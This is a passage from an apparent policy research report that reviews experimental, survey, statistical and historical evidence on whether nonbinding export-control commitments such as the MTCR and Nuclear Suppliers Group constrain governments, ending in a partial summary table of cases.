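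Peer evaluation did no better. Players took points from those who produced most, but losing points did not change what a player did next. Evaluation may have made pledges more cautious. When it was added to pledges without penalties, the share of ambitious pledges fell from 33 to 16 percent, though that difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. A tree in Indonesia is admittedly a weak substitute for a government's reputation. But Del Ponte and colleagues find much the same in earlier experiments, where the effect of peer evaluation ranged from mildly positive to none and tended to fade.

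### Students in place of governments and firms

Participants took home about US$8 on average in Singapore and $24 in Munich. Experiments with students playing for such sums can show whether and how a procedure changes behavior when everything else stays the same, but not how large the change would be for a government that wants to sell a reactor or a company with a model ready to release.

The error could be in either direction. Even without review, the Magdeburg students gave up 46 percent of the chip money they could have kept, and a company that answers to shareholders may start with much less goodwill. But the players were anonymous, whereas governments deal with one another for decades under their own names.

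The Magdeburg players also had far better information than members of real regimes do. They saw every contribution, in units that anyone could compare. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that countries stated their Paris pledges in different terms, which makes it hard to tell who is doing more. Members of a supplier regime may never learn of a secret sale. These differences give no reason to expect review to work better among governments than it did in Magdeburg. Schmidt and Ockenfels also caution that a new style of negotiation would not automatically bring more cooperation outside the laboratory.

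### How voters judge a broken pledge

Governments answer to voters, who might object to a broken promise even if other governments did nothing about it. Tingley and Tomz (2020), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, tested whether a pledge changes what voters want. They asked 2,230 American adults to imagine either that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25 percent, or that it had refused. Respondents then chose between a 25 percent cut costing households $32 a month and a 10 percent cut costing $10. The share preferring the larger cut was 36 percent without a pledge and 65 percent with one. Telling some respondents that the agreement had no penalties made no difference.

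Cost limited this effect. In a follow-up survey of 1,574 people, the pledge raised support for the larger cut from 27 to 63 percent when that cut cost $64 a month. At $128, support rose only from 19 to 45 percent, so most respondents would have settled for the smaller cut and broken the promise. A weak pledge can also reduce support for doing more. In a third survey, of 1,248 people, support for the larger cut was 28 percent after a pledge of only 10 percent, lower than with no pledge.

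These results probably overstate the pressure a government would face, because the questions identified which policies would honor the pledge and which would violate it. Voters rarely get such clear information, especially about export licenses that governments discuss in confidence.

Tingley and Tomz's *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* examined how foreign criticism of a country for breaking its emissions pledge affects public approval of its government. All 2,884 respondents in the main survey read that the United States had pledged a 25 percent cut. Without foreign criticism, 17 percent approved if the government then did nothing, 64 percent if it cut emissions by 5 percent, and 73 percent if it kept the pledge in full. A fifth of the promised cut therefore produced most of the gain in approval that full compliance did. When respondents also read that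 many countries had said the United States should be ashamed, approval of the 5 percent cut fell to 42 percent. The other two figures hardly changed.

If foreign countries criticize only broken pledges, the reward for full rather than partial compliance rises from 9 points to about 30. However, a government can easily recover much of what it loses from criticism. Apologizing and promising to do better cut the loss from 22 points to 8, while defiance cut it only to 16.

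Every respondent in that survey read about a pledge, so low approval of doing nothing may reflect support for climate policy more than dislike of broken promises. Chaudoin (2012) separated the two in a survey experiment on trade agreements. Learning that their leader had broken an agreement affected people with no opinion on trade but had little effect on those who already favored or opposed free trade. Few voters have firm views on missile parts or AI model testing, so voters might well object to a broken promise about either if they heard about it.

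Praise may also work where shaming fails. In *Catching flies with vinegar or honey?*, a survey experiment on a hypothetical ban on explosive weapons, foreign praise raised public support for joining, but foreign shaming did not. The experiment did not test whether praise helps countries keep agreements they have already joined.

Approving or disapproving in a survey has no consequences for the respondent, and Tingley and Tomz note that the effects might have been smaller if they had asked about particular politicians. The surveys are even weaker evidence about companies, which have no voters. Customers, employees and investors could play a similar role, but these surveys did not ask about them.

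### Which governments respond to criticism

Astrid Dannenberg, who helped design the Magdeburg experiment, and the political scientist David Victor have surveyed specialists on related questions. These surveys measure opinion and have no random assignment, so they cannot show what causes compliance. In *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy*, Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022) found that experts considered the boldest climate pledges to be the most credible as well. The quality of a country's political institutions explained more of the variation in credibility than any other factor, while the costs and benefits of cutting emissions explained little. According to Inside Climate News' *Is the Paris Agreement Working?*, the survey ended in 2020, during the first Trump administration, which partly explains the poor rating of the United States.

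This is more hopeful than the result from Singapore, where players kept their pledges by pledging only what was easy. But experts may trust a bold pledge because they think the government wanted to act anyway. That would be a selection effect, and the pledge itself might have changed nothing.

In a 2023 study, Dannenberg, Victor and two colleagues asked climate negotiators about naming and shaming. KPBS (2023), a San Diego public broadcaster, quotes co-author Emily Carlton as saying that it is most likely to work on countries with strong institutions. Those are largely the countries whose pledges the experts already trusted, so criticism may have the least effect on the countries that most need it. Trade measures might influence those countries, but support for such measures was also concentrated in rich countries with strong institutions, especially in Europe, according to a companion paper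 described in UC San Diego's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act*. Other countries saw trade measures as less legitimate and more of a risk to cooperation.

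## Statistical studies of the supplier regimes

Researchers cannot randomly assign governments to a supplier regime, so they have to rely on records of what governments sold and what buyers acquired.

To find out whether joining the MTCR changed a government's behavior, researchers need figures for its missile-related exports for several years before and after it joined, since low exports afterward are weak evidence of an effect if they were already low. They also need a group of similar governments that stayed out, in case missile-related exports were falling everywhere. Even then, they have to correct for the selection effect, because a government that has just decided to tighten its controls is more likely to apply for membership. A dispute over a rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) shows how hard that correction is.

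### Do commitments constrain governments or only screen them?

Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty bars governments that accept it from restricting ordinary international payments, such as payments for imports. Unlike the promises in a supplier regime, this obligation is legally binding, and a government cannot formally take back its acceptance. But the IMF neither rewards governments directly for accepting it nor punishes them for declining.

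Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that a government that accepts the obligation not to restrict payments stakes its reputation on keeping it. Using records of up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, and allowing for economic conditions, Simmons estimated that acceptance made a government up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments.

Von Stein objected in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the IMF usually urges countries to sign only after they have removed most of their restrictions. In the same data, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent over roughly the four years before they signed. Von Stein compared the problem to testing a drug by letting people choose whether to take it.

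Statistical controls remove only the differences that researchers can measure. Suppose a finance minister becomes convinced that payments should be free. The country is now more likely to sign and less likely to restrict, yet no dataset records the minister's change of mind. Von Stein represents the two tendencies with separate equations:

tendency to sign = θ + wγ + μ

tendency to restrict = α + xβ + ε

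Here w and x are the measured conditions, γ and β are their weights, θ and α are baselines, and μ and ε cover everything unmeasured. The minister's conversion raises μ and lowers ε. An ordinary regression treats μ and ε as unrelated, so it attributes the fall in restrictions to the signature. Von Stein estimated their correlation at −0.53 among signatories and corrected for it. After this correction, signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in its first year without restrictions, and made almost no difference after that. By this estimate, selection accounted for between 31 and 95 percent of the apparent effect.

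Von Stein concluded that Article VIII may work mainly by screening out governments that do not intend to comply, because joining takes enough effort to deter them.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a commitment can both attract governments that already intend to comply and constrain them afterward. A government may be sincere when it signs but later face temptations it did not foresee, and its reputation then gives it a reason to resist them. They also argued that some countries lift restrictions early to make sure they can comply once they sign, in which case the treaty caused the restrictions to be lifted. Von Stein had doubted a version of this argument because countries restricted payments more often in later years than in the year they signed, which would have damaged any reputation they were trying to build.

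Simmons and Hopkins raised serious statistical objections to von Stein's model. It included a variable that perfectly identified most signatories, and such a model cannot produce reliable estimates however much data it has. They also reran the model assuming that its error terms, μ and ε, were unrelated, which removes only the correction for unmeasured selection.

| Years since the country last restricted payments | Reduction in the chance of restrictions, without the correction (percentage points) | The same, with the correction |
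|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 16.4 | 12.9 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The correction lowers the estimate by only about 4 points in the first two rows of the table. Most of the gap between Simmons's 27 points and von Stein's 13 came from other choices, mainly how each model adjusted for the time since a country's last restriction. But the table also weakens Simmons's original result, because the effect nearly disappears after two years even without the correction.

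Simmons and Hopkins then abandoned this kind of model and compared signatories with very similar countries that had not signed. The countries in each pair had restricted payments equally often over four years. They were also alike on many other measures, including openness to foreign capital and membership in the world trade system, which served as signs of political will. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, although the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 3.9 to 43.1.

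Matching works only if the measured variables capture everything that matters, and von Stein argued that they do not. Simmons and Hopkins also found matches for only 42 to 47 of their 66 signatories, and the matched signatories were unusual. In one matched sample, about two-thirds were still restricting payments the year before they signed, compared with 31 percent of signatories in general. These countries had the most room to improve, so the estimate may be right for them and too high for the rest.

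The IMF may also have required some of the signatories' improvement before they signed, since it has generally not let countries sign while they still had restrictions. A supplier regime that requires applicants to pass export laws before they join could similarly change their behavior, even if the promise had no further effect after they joined.

### What binding treaties achieve on average

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, gathered 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders describes a ten-year project that sifted 24,096 records. Treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. Hoffman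 and colleagues therefore doubt the value of treaties that have no enforcement mechanisms and don't regulate trade or finance.

Supplier regimes regulate trade, but they do so for security reasons and have no enforcement. In both respects they are more like the treaties with poor records than like the IMF's payments rule. If binding security treaties usually fail, we should not expect much from a nonbinding regime without direct evidence that it works.

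One reason not to lower expectations further, however, is that a treaty can miss its goal even when its members change their conduct, for instance if outsiders supply what the members refuse to sell. The way successful treaties work is also mildly encouraging. According to *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, a commentary that draws on the synthesis, they succeed through socialization and norms, not only through long-term legal mechanisms. Governments that meet every year to discuss export licenses may influence one another similarly without a treaty.

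### What buyers obtained

Barkley (2008), in *Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, examined which of 119 countries acquired ballistic missiles between 1967 and 1997. A country was more likely to acquire them the more of its neighbors had them. Norms arising from the MTCR made acquisition less likely, but not by enough to offset the effect of neighbors' missiles. Surface-to-air missiles, which shoot down aircraft, made acquisition more likely, because ballistic missiles could get past a rival's air defenses and a country with good air defenses of its own had less to fear from retaliation.

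This result is favorable to the MTCR, and the study accounted for the threats buyers faced. But the regime existed for only the last decade of the period studied, and the Cold War ended in that same decade. The Arms Control Association's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* defends the regime's contribution but concedes that the end of the Cold War and the decline of conflict between states played major roles. Some buyers may also have lost interest or run short of money.

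*The State of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Knox, 2017) compiled data on all the ballistic missiles countries held as of May 2017 and traced their spread over time and by region. Knox concluded that the regime had slowed the spread and confined new missile powers to fairly basic models. But a count like this cannot show what would have happened without the regime, and newcomers would probably start with basic missiles anyway because those are the easiest to build and operate. Knox also found that members had subverted the regime and that importing missiles can lead a buyer to produce its own, so even a few breaches could do lasting damage.

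Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* found that sensitive nuclear transfers are an important determinant of proliferation. If the NSG prevented such transfers, it probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. But the finding is about the effects on countries that receive help, so it doesn't show whether the NSG stopped anyone from giving it.

### Smuggling through member countries

Starks (2024), in *Investigating 21st Century Proliferation Pathways*, used data on illegal exports to test the effect of membership in all four regimes. Starks traced 1,039 illegal movements of dual-use goods among 100 countries, using cases against exporters that the US Commerce Department publishes in unusual detail. The cases covered 2008 to 2022. If an American firm shipped electronics to Russia through Estonia, Starks counted the legs to Estonia and Russia separately. Smugglers choose a middleman partly for the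 middleman's other connections, so the shipments are not independent of one another. An ordinary regression would assume they were, so Starks used a statistical model designed for networks.

Starks scored each country from 0 to 4 by the number of regimes it belonged to in 2008, and expected countries with higher scores to appear less often in the smuggling network because their controls should be stronger. In a model that combined sending and receiving, membership had no significant effect. When Starks separated the two, countries in more regimes were more likely to receive illegal shipments (a coefficient of 0.153, with a standard error of 0.042) but about as likely as others to send them on (−0.001, with a standard error of 0.025).

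Starks suggests that exports to members typically attract less scrutiny, which would make members convenient places to route goods through. The Netherlands, which belongs to all four regimes, is one of the main conduits in the data. But membership may not be the cause. The model controlled for wealth, distance, national power and economic globalization, but not for how much each country legally bought from the United States, and members may buy more. Countries whose officials help American investigators may also appear in more published cases.

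Starks's membership scores are fixed in 2008, so they also cannot show what happened when a country joined a regime. India is scored as a nonmember throughout, although it joined three of the regimes between 2016 and 2018. The results also concern private smuggling, not government decisions to approve sales. They are therefore relevant to how well members enforce their controls, but hardly at all to whether members keep their promise to refuse dangerous buyers.

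### What members sold

Studies of members' own sales come closest to measuring constraint, but there are very few of them. *Exporting Mass Destruction?* (Fuhrmann 2008) was the first systematic analysis of what determines trade in dual-use goods. In 2024, Starks still described large quantitative studies of proliferation as relatively rare.

Fuhrmann studied licensed US exports of dual-use goods to 128 countries between 1991 and 2001 to test the theory that governments promote these exports to countries with which they share security guarantees and restrict them to countries that pose a threat. Democracies received more. But countries that had acquired or pursued weapons of mass destruction did not necessarily receive less, although the main purpose of three of the four regimes is to keep sensitive goods from weapons programs.

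Fuhrmann's result does not show that the United States broke its commitments. The countries that had acquired such weapons presumably include American allies such as Britain and France, which no regime asks the United States to refuse. Export totals also don't show which items were licensed, so officials could have approved hundreds of ordinary machine parts for a country while refusing it the few that a weapons program needs. The result also gives no evidence that the commitments constrained the United States, because it belonged to at least three of the regimes throughout, and the data include no period outside them and no nonmember for comparison.

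Members may also have had their own reasons for restraint. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, found that suppliers' strategic characteristics best explain which of them provide sensitive nuclear assistance, and found no support for explanations based on economic motives. A study would therefore have to account for a supplier's strategic position before crediting the NSG with its restraint. The result also suggests that lost sales may be the wrong measure of temptation for the most dangerous transfers. An arrangement that only protects exporters from being undercut will not restrain a government that wants to arm an enemy's enemy.

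Researchers have more often studied conventional arms, whose export from the European Union (EU) has been covered by a code of conduct since 1998. The code was nonbinding until 2008, when it became law, and one of its eight criteria concerns human rights in the destination country. The political scientist Erickson compared EU arms transfers between 1990 and 2010 with the recipients' human rights records and found that practice often departed from policy. Erickson argues that national priorities and material interests can prevail when the EU relies on its members to carry out a policy. *Normative power and organized hypocrisy* examines arms exports to Libya between 2005 and 2010 and concludes that members knew the risks, preferred commercial advantage to restraint, and "comprehensively violated" the export principles.

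These findings concern compliance, however, and governments that often broke the criteria might have sold even more without them. Social Europe's *Arms exports and human rights* (2023) argues that the EU does influence whether values or interests govern arms exports, though it could do more. Comparing the same governments' sales before 1998, from 1998 to 2008 and after 2008 would be a better test, because it would show whether sales changed when the governments promised to follow the criteria and again when that promise became law.

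Schulze, Pamp and Thurner (2017), in *Economic Incentives and the Effectiveness of Nonproliferation Norms*, studied one exporter over a much longer period. They analyzed Germany's exports of major conventional weapons from 1953 to 2013, modeling first whether Germany supplied a country and then how much it sent. Germany often sold to countries that were at war, in civil war or seriously violating human rights, contrary to its professed standards. After 1990, however, it fully complied with multilateral arms embargoes. Schulze and colleagues attribute the failures to ambiguous norms and opaque decisions. An embargo forbids sales to a named country, whereas a human rights criterion leaves officials to decide in private how serious violations must be to rule out a sale.

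The supplier regimes' guidelines are closer to the criteria that Germany often ignored, because they too leave each government to judge the buyer. Clarity may not fully explain Germany's record, though, because UN Security Council embargoes are legally binding as well as clear.

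## Case histories of the supplier regimes

Diplomatic archives and news reports sometimes show whether a government wanted to make a particular sale, which export statistics seldom do. They can also show who objected and what the objector threatened or offered. The well-known cases can show how a promise succeeds or fails under pressure, but not how often, because disputes that members settled quietly leave little trace and so are underrepresented.

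### The nuclear suppliers before and after Iraq

After India's nuclear test in 1974, the United States wanted the other suppliers to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. They found it hardest to agree on full-scope safeguards, which require a buyer to accept international inspection of all its nuclear facilities, not just the imported ones. Without this condition, a country could buy a reactor, let inspectors into it, and make bomb material at an uninspected site.

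Before the first meeting, France ruled out making full-scope safeguards a condition of nuclear exports. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) reconstructs the talks from British archives. In 1975, British officials believed that four of the seven suppliers supported the condition and that two more would accept it if France did. But France had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), considered it discriminatory to tie exports to the treaty, and did not want a nuclear version of COCOM. The group published its guidelines without the condition.

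In March 1977 France did cancel one important sale, of a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, that it had agreed to supply to Pakistan. The guidelines asked only for "restraint" in exporting such plants. The Carter administration had made reprocessing its priority and pressed France privately, so American diplomacy probably explains the cancellation better than the guidelines do.

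The full group stopped meeting from late 1977 until 1991. France opposed further meetings, saying that developing countries would resent them, and the United States preferred to wait for an international study of nuclear fuel. The gap gives some idea of how useful the meetings were. As early as 1976, British officials saw signs that Pakistan was seeking inverters, electrical devices that are common in elevators but whose high-frequency versions can drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. No common list covered these versions. Britain decided to control them only in the autumn of 1978. It then had to ask other manufacturing countries one at a time to do the same, and by that time Pakistan had working centrifuges.

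Stewart thinks regular meetings would probably have given the suppliers a place to coordinate such controls. That is plausible, but Britain had other reasons to avoid the group. It was wary of raising the matter with the Soviet Union, which was a member, because it feared driving Pakistan closer to Moscow. In 1981, Britain took its proposal for controls on centrifuge parts to the Zangger Committee, a separate group of suppliers that interprets the NPT's export rules. Even if the group had met every year, Britain might have withheld some of its information.

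Meanwhile, the two superpowers cooperated well. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs 2017) describes an understanding between them to keep their rivalry out of the group. When officials in Ukraine shipped heavy water, which some reactors need, in lots just under the 1,000-kilogram threshold for controls, the Soviet government cracked down on them. Neither superpower wanted its clients or neighbors to have the bomb, so the two faced a coordination problem and needed no penalties to restrain them.

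The members finally adopted full-scope safeguards in 1992, after France changed its position. France had let it be known by March 1991 that it was ready to accept the condition, and it joined the NPT in 1992. Accounts of the group often credit the discovery of Iraq's secret program, but that discovery better explains the new controls on dual-use goods. As a party to the NPT, Iraq had already accepted inspection of all its declared nuclear activities, so the rule would not have stopped sales to it. Most other members had already announced some version of the rule, the United States in a 1978 law, though British officials noted that the terms varied and that governments had applied them unevenly. The new commitment was therefore fairly shallow for most members. It also had exceptions for safety and for existing contracts, and Russia and China later relied on both.

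### Condor II and Brazil's rockets

When the MTCR began in 1987, companies from its founding members were supplying an Argentine missile project, the Condor II. Argentina had lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, and its air force wanted a missile that could carry 500 kilograms more than 1,000 kilometers. According to NTI, Iraq agreed to pay just over three-quarters of the cost, more than $3 billion, and Egypt acted as go-between. More than 150 West European engineers and twenty firms contributed. The main contractors included West German, Italian and French companies, whose governments had just promised to refuse such exports by default.

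Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, blames both lax enforcement and trade policies that favored exports over controls. The members discussed the Condor at their first policy meeting, in September 1988, and the United States pressed Italy and West Germany to tighten their laws. It also prosecuted Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born scientist, for conspiring to export missile materials. Egypt's president dismissed his defense minister over the smuggling, and Egypt left the project in 1989. That September, American officials told Argentina's new president, Carlos Menem, that Argentina could lose US credits if the work went on. A year later, Menem told President George H. W. Bush that the work had stopped.

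Bowen attributes the cancellation largely to the members' embargo and American diplomatic pressure. But the project had also run out of money. Iraq withdrew its funding in 1989, when Argentina had inflation of 40 percent a month and was behind on its foreign debt. NTI cites an estimate that finishing the missile alone would have cost Argentina at least $6.6 billion. The missile never had a full flight test, and its guidance system still did not work. Menem also wanted a closer relationship with Washington. Busso's *La relación Argentina-Estados Unidos en la post-guerra fría* describes that relationship as the pivot of Argentine foreign policy from 1989.

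Lack of money could explain why Argentina stopped work, but not why it handed over the parts. *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq* (Los Angeles Times, 1993) reports that air force officers held back key components, including two guidance systems and three computers, and that Argentina surrendered them only after much American insistence. In return, Argentina wanted to buy sensitive technology, and the United States offered to sponsor it for membership of the MTCR. American bargaining explains the dismantling well. The regime itself probably contributed by making parts scarcer and more expensive during the project's last years, and by giving Argentina a group worth joining.

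Brazil had two military missile programs and a satellite launcher, the VLS, which used much the same technology. Bowen reports that the embargo nearly halted work on the launcher, although Brazil had reportedly obtained some guidance technology on the black market. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2023), the American policy of not assisting Brazil's launches also slowed the development of its missile technology.

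France's part in this story is some of the best evidence that the regime constrained a member. France argued that the guidelines should not block exports to peaceful space programs, and it was considering transferring rocket-engine technology to Brazil and India. The Bush administration persuaded it not to approve the transfers, citing the risk that the technology would end up in missiles. France therefore refused sales it had regarded as legitimate. But the request came from its most powerful ally, so France may have been responding more to the United States than to the guidelines.

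The United States was less strict with itself. Brazil had sent rocket casings to the United States for heat treatment, and the Pentagon considered returning them a clear violation of American missile policy. The State Department disagreed, arguing that a refusal would damage relations and weaken a Brazilian president who favored nonproliferation. The United States returned seven casings. After complaints from the Pentagon and Congress, the State Department assured the other members that American policy had not changed.

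Brazil gave up its military missiles and joined the regime in 1995, but it kept its space launcher. In 1993 the Clinton administration had decided that new members could keep civilian rockets and buy technology for them. Opponents warned that the regime would become a "missile supermarket." Aaron Karp, writing for the Arms Control Association, defends such deals as the basis of the regime's expansion and notes that Brazil joined after winning access to American help with its space program. On his account, Brazil changed course partly because the United States offered that help.

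### Delay, higher cost and the limits of denial

Few defenders of the MTCR now claim that it can stop a determined buyer. In *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, Spector (2018) credits diplomacy based on the regime's standards with nine successes, including the end of Condor II and of missile or launcher programs in Taiwan, Brazil and South Africa. Outside events, such as changes of leadership and the collapse of the Soviet Union, helped in virtually all of them, but Spector argues that the regime enabled diplomats to exploit those openings. Bowen argues that India's missiles would have been much further along by 1997 without the embargo.

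Alberque and Wright (2021), in *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, conclude that the regime can delay a missile program and raise its cost, but can't prevent or reverse it unless members add separate rewards or punishments. Mistry (2003), a prominent critic, takes a similar view in *Beyond the MTCR*, arguing that the regime may temporarily weaken a government's determination to build missiles but cannot prevent their eventual development.

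The two camps disagree more about whether the delay was worthwhile. It was valuable in Argentina, where money ran out and a new president with other priorities took office before the missile was ready. No such change came in time in India or North Korea. Denying exports can also backfire. Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu, another critic writing for the Arms Control Association, quotes an official justification for India's missile program that cited the need to reduce the country's vulnerability to embargoes. Sidhu adds that even ardent supporters of the MTCR acknowledge that it may have revived flagging domestic support for some programs.

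Kemp (2014) takes this criticism further in the nuclear case, arguing in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that almost any state can now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or controlled imports. According to Kemp in MIT News' *3 Questions*, the research covered 21 centrifuge programs and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. The technological barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert*, a news article on the study, reports that 14 countries obtained centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Kemp therefore wants governments to concentrate on why states seek nuclear weapons.

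Pakistan's heavy buying from European suppliers shows that importing was convenient, but it doesn't prove that Pakistan had no alternative, so the case isn't the counterexample it seems to be. Kemp concedes that controls still help against more advanced centrifuges and other routes to a bomb. They can also hinder badly organized programs, as in Libya and possibly Iraq.

Kemp's argument is about what buyers can do, so it does not show that suppliers broke their promises. But an exporter that expects the buyer to get centrifuges anyway has less reason to keep such a promise and lose the sale.

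### Russia's rocket engines for India

The Soviet Union agreed in June 1990 to follow the MTCR's guidelines without joining. Five months later, its space industry agreed to sell India cryogenic rocket engines, which burn supercooled fuel, and the technology to make them. The guidelines put such engines and the factories that make them in their most restricted category. Moscow said that the engines were for launching satellites and that the sale was consistent with its pledge.

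The other governments disagreed. In May 1992 the United States announced that all the MTCR's members had judged the deal inconsistent with the guidelines, according to a statement archived by the Federation of American Scientists. It then barred the Russian and Indian space organizations from American exports, imports and government contracts for two years, but said it might waive the sanctions if the deal ended. Russia, which had inherited the contract, carried on. Bowen explains that its military industry did not want to lose the freedom to export.

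The Clinton administration threatened further sanctions in June 1993. American officials also held out the prospect of "billions" in space contracts, including the chance to launch American satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia to Scale Back Missile Technology Sale to India* (1993). In July Russia agreed to freeze the sale and renegotiate it. India Environment Portal's *Russia`s selfish volte face* reported that Yuri Koptev, the head of the Russian Space Agency, explained the decision by saying he expected good relations with the United States to bring in about $600 million, compared with $350 million from India.

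An American official estimated that the engines might sell for only $2 million or $3 million each without the technology, so most of the contract's value lay in the technology Russia agreed to withhold. According to FlightGlobal, the original deal covered two engines and the technology, while the new one covered seven flight engines and two test mock-ups.

The order of events helps explain why Russia gave way. Russia did not yield when every member of the regime judged that it was breaking its promise, and it still had not yielded a year after the first sanctions. It gave way once the United States combined a new threat with an offer worth more than the contract. We can't separate the effect of the threat from that of the offer, but neither peer disapproval nor reputation seems to have been enough.

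Reputation also gave Russia a reason to keep the contract. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* quotes the chairman of Russia's parliament as saying that scrapping it would be "a national disgrace." *Pravda* asked who would deal with Russia again if it depended so much on the United States. A supplier that breaks a contract to keep its promise of restraint may gain other suppliers' trust but lose its customers' trust.

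Russia may not have withheld as much as it promised, either. Glavkosmos, the space industry's commercial arm, said after the July agreement that it had already transferred about 80 percent of the technology and would continue until the government ordered it to stop. An American diplomatic source replied that India could not complete the engines without the rest. Bowen cites later reports that transfers continued in 1993, and that Russia completed 60 to 80 percent of them.

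The regime still affected how the United States used its power. A 1990 U.S. law required sanctions for exports that the MTCR's guidelines prohibit, using the regime's common list to define the offense. But the law also forbade the president to impose sanctions if another member's government had authorized the export, unless fraud was involved. Russia joined in 1995 and so gained protection from the sanctions it had faced over India. The United States kept other means of pressure. Zaborsky (2000) reports that the State and Defense Departments saw agreements on access to the satellite-launch market as a way to encourage restraint by Russia, China and Ukraine.

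Business Today's *Game-changer for ISRO* (2025) reported in December that Russia had agreed to transfer all the technology for a newer rocket engine, the RD-191M, to India's space agency. By then India had belonged to the MTCR for nine years. *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) points out that the guidelines formally give members no preferential treatment. But members have long traded missile technology with one another, as when the United States supplied Trident missiles to Britain. Such a transfer to India was unacceptable in 1993 but apparently became acceptable once India was a member.

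### Reactors and fuel for India and Pakistan

The full-scope safeguards rule barred most nuclear sales to India and Pakistan, because neither would open all its nuclear sites to inspectors. Russia wanted to sell India power reactors anyway. It told the NSG that the sale fell under an agreement it had signed with India in 1988, four years before the rule. The United States asked for proof that this agreement included a commercial contract for the reactors. Russia never supplied that proof, and the sale went ahead.

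In 2001 Russia also shipped fuel for two American-built reactors at Tarapur in India. This time it invoked the safety exception, which allows exports that are essential for operating an existing plant safely. Hibbs reports that virtually all the group's members thought these exports violated the guidelines. Russia suspended the supply in 2004.

That suspension may be the clearest sign of peer pressure working without sanctions, but it did not last. Russia invoked the same exception in 2006, for the same reactors, and met little opposition. The rule had not changed, but the United States, which had led the objections to Russia's nuclear trade with India, now wanted to sell to India too and had announced that it would negotiate its own nuclear agreement.

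The United States then sought an exemption for India rather than selling in violation of the rule. It first considered proposing criteria that India would have to meet, but then joined France and Russia, which also hoped to sell reactors, in insisting on an unconditional exemption for India alone. Several members had reservations, and the United States applied diplomatic pressure until they gave way in September 2008. The rule did burden the United States, which spent three years and considerable diplomatic effort on lifting it for India. But it prevented sales only until the most powerful suppliers agreed that they wanted to make them.

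China had a similar interest in Pakistan. When it joined the group in 2004, it said it would keep fueling two reactors it had already exported to Chashma, and it mentioned no plans for more. Two years later, Pakistani officials said China intended to supply more reactors but would not announce them until the U.S.-India agreement was approved. In 2010 China announced two more for Chashma. It said an earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them but, like Russia, offered no evidence of an existing contract.

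The United States has formally contested China's claim since 2010. By 2017, according to Hibbs, the members as a whole had stopped actively pursuing the matter at their meetings, and China had gone on to build more plants at Chashma and Karachi.

China probably sold the reactors to Pakistan because it valued the sales and the alliance, and expected no serious penalty. The Pakistani officials' account suggests that China had planned the sales before India's exemption and was waiting for a convenient moment, so they don't seem to be the retaliation that a repeated game would predict. The exemption gave China political cover and made it awkward for the United States to object. The managerial theory doesn't explain the sales either, because nobody misunderstood the rule and China had the means to follow it.

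### Drones and the deadlock over new rules

The MTCR's presumption against exporting large missiles also covers large drones, even those bought for surveillance or conventional combat. As demand for such drones grew, the United States proposed looser treatment for those that fly no faster than 800 kilometers an hour. Alberque and Wright report that the United States failed to win consensus and then acted alone. In 2020 it announced that it would treat these slower drones as less sensitive items, whose export each government may judge case by case.

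American supporters of looser rules had a reasonable argument. Hudson Institute's *Modernizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* argues that including drones had damaged the regime's core purpose of stopping the spread of missiles that can deliver weapons of mass destruction. A government could accept that argument without wanting to arm dangerous buyers. Still, the United States adopted its own reading of the rules without the other members' agreement. Alberque and Wright expect such unilateral readings to begin a broader move away from the presumption of refusal.

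The failed proposal shows that consensus protects old rules as well as blocking new ones. Hibbs expects that, in the short term, this will discourage attempts to roll back the nuclear guidelines. Members can also use their veto in unrelated disputes. Italy blocked India's application to the MTCR after India arrested two Italian servicemen. By 2015 China was refusing to support India's entry into the NSG as long as the United States kept China out of the MTCR.

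Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made agreement even harder, because both countries belong to the MTCR and Russia was chairing it at the time. Brockmann and colleagues found that some coordination between Russia and the Western members broke down completely while other activities continued. They suggested that members concentrate on technical work and consider majority voting for a few nonbinding decisions. Russia has been vetoing new list entries, so some governments have turned to controls under their own laws, including for quantum computers and semiconductors.

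Britain's experience with inverters is the closest precedent for this turn to parallel national controls. Governments now have detailed common lists, and their licensing officials have been in contact for decades, so they may copy one another faster than suppliers did in 1978. But as in 1978, buyers can turn to a country that hasn't adopted the new control, because it has made no promise about those goods.

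The deadlock also helps to separate governments' motives. When a government restricts a product that its regime has failed to list, it must be acting on its own security interests or pressure from an ally, because it made no promise to the regime about that product. Some of the restraint that governments showed under the common lists may have had the same causes.

### Who gave way, and to whom

| What the member wanted | Who objected, and how | What happened |
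|---|---|---|
| France: to allow rocket-engine technology for Brazil and India | The United States, by persuasion | Restraint |
| Russia: to sell India rocket engines and their technology, 1990–1993 | The United States, with sanctions and then a large offer | Partial restraint |
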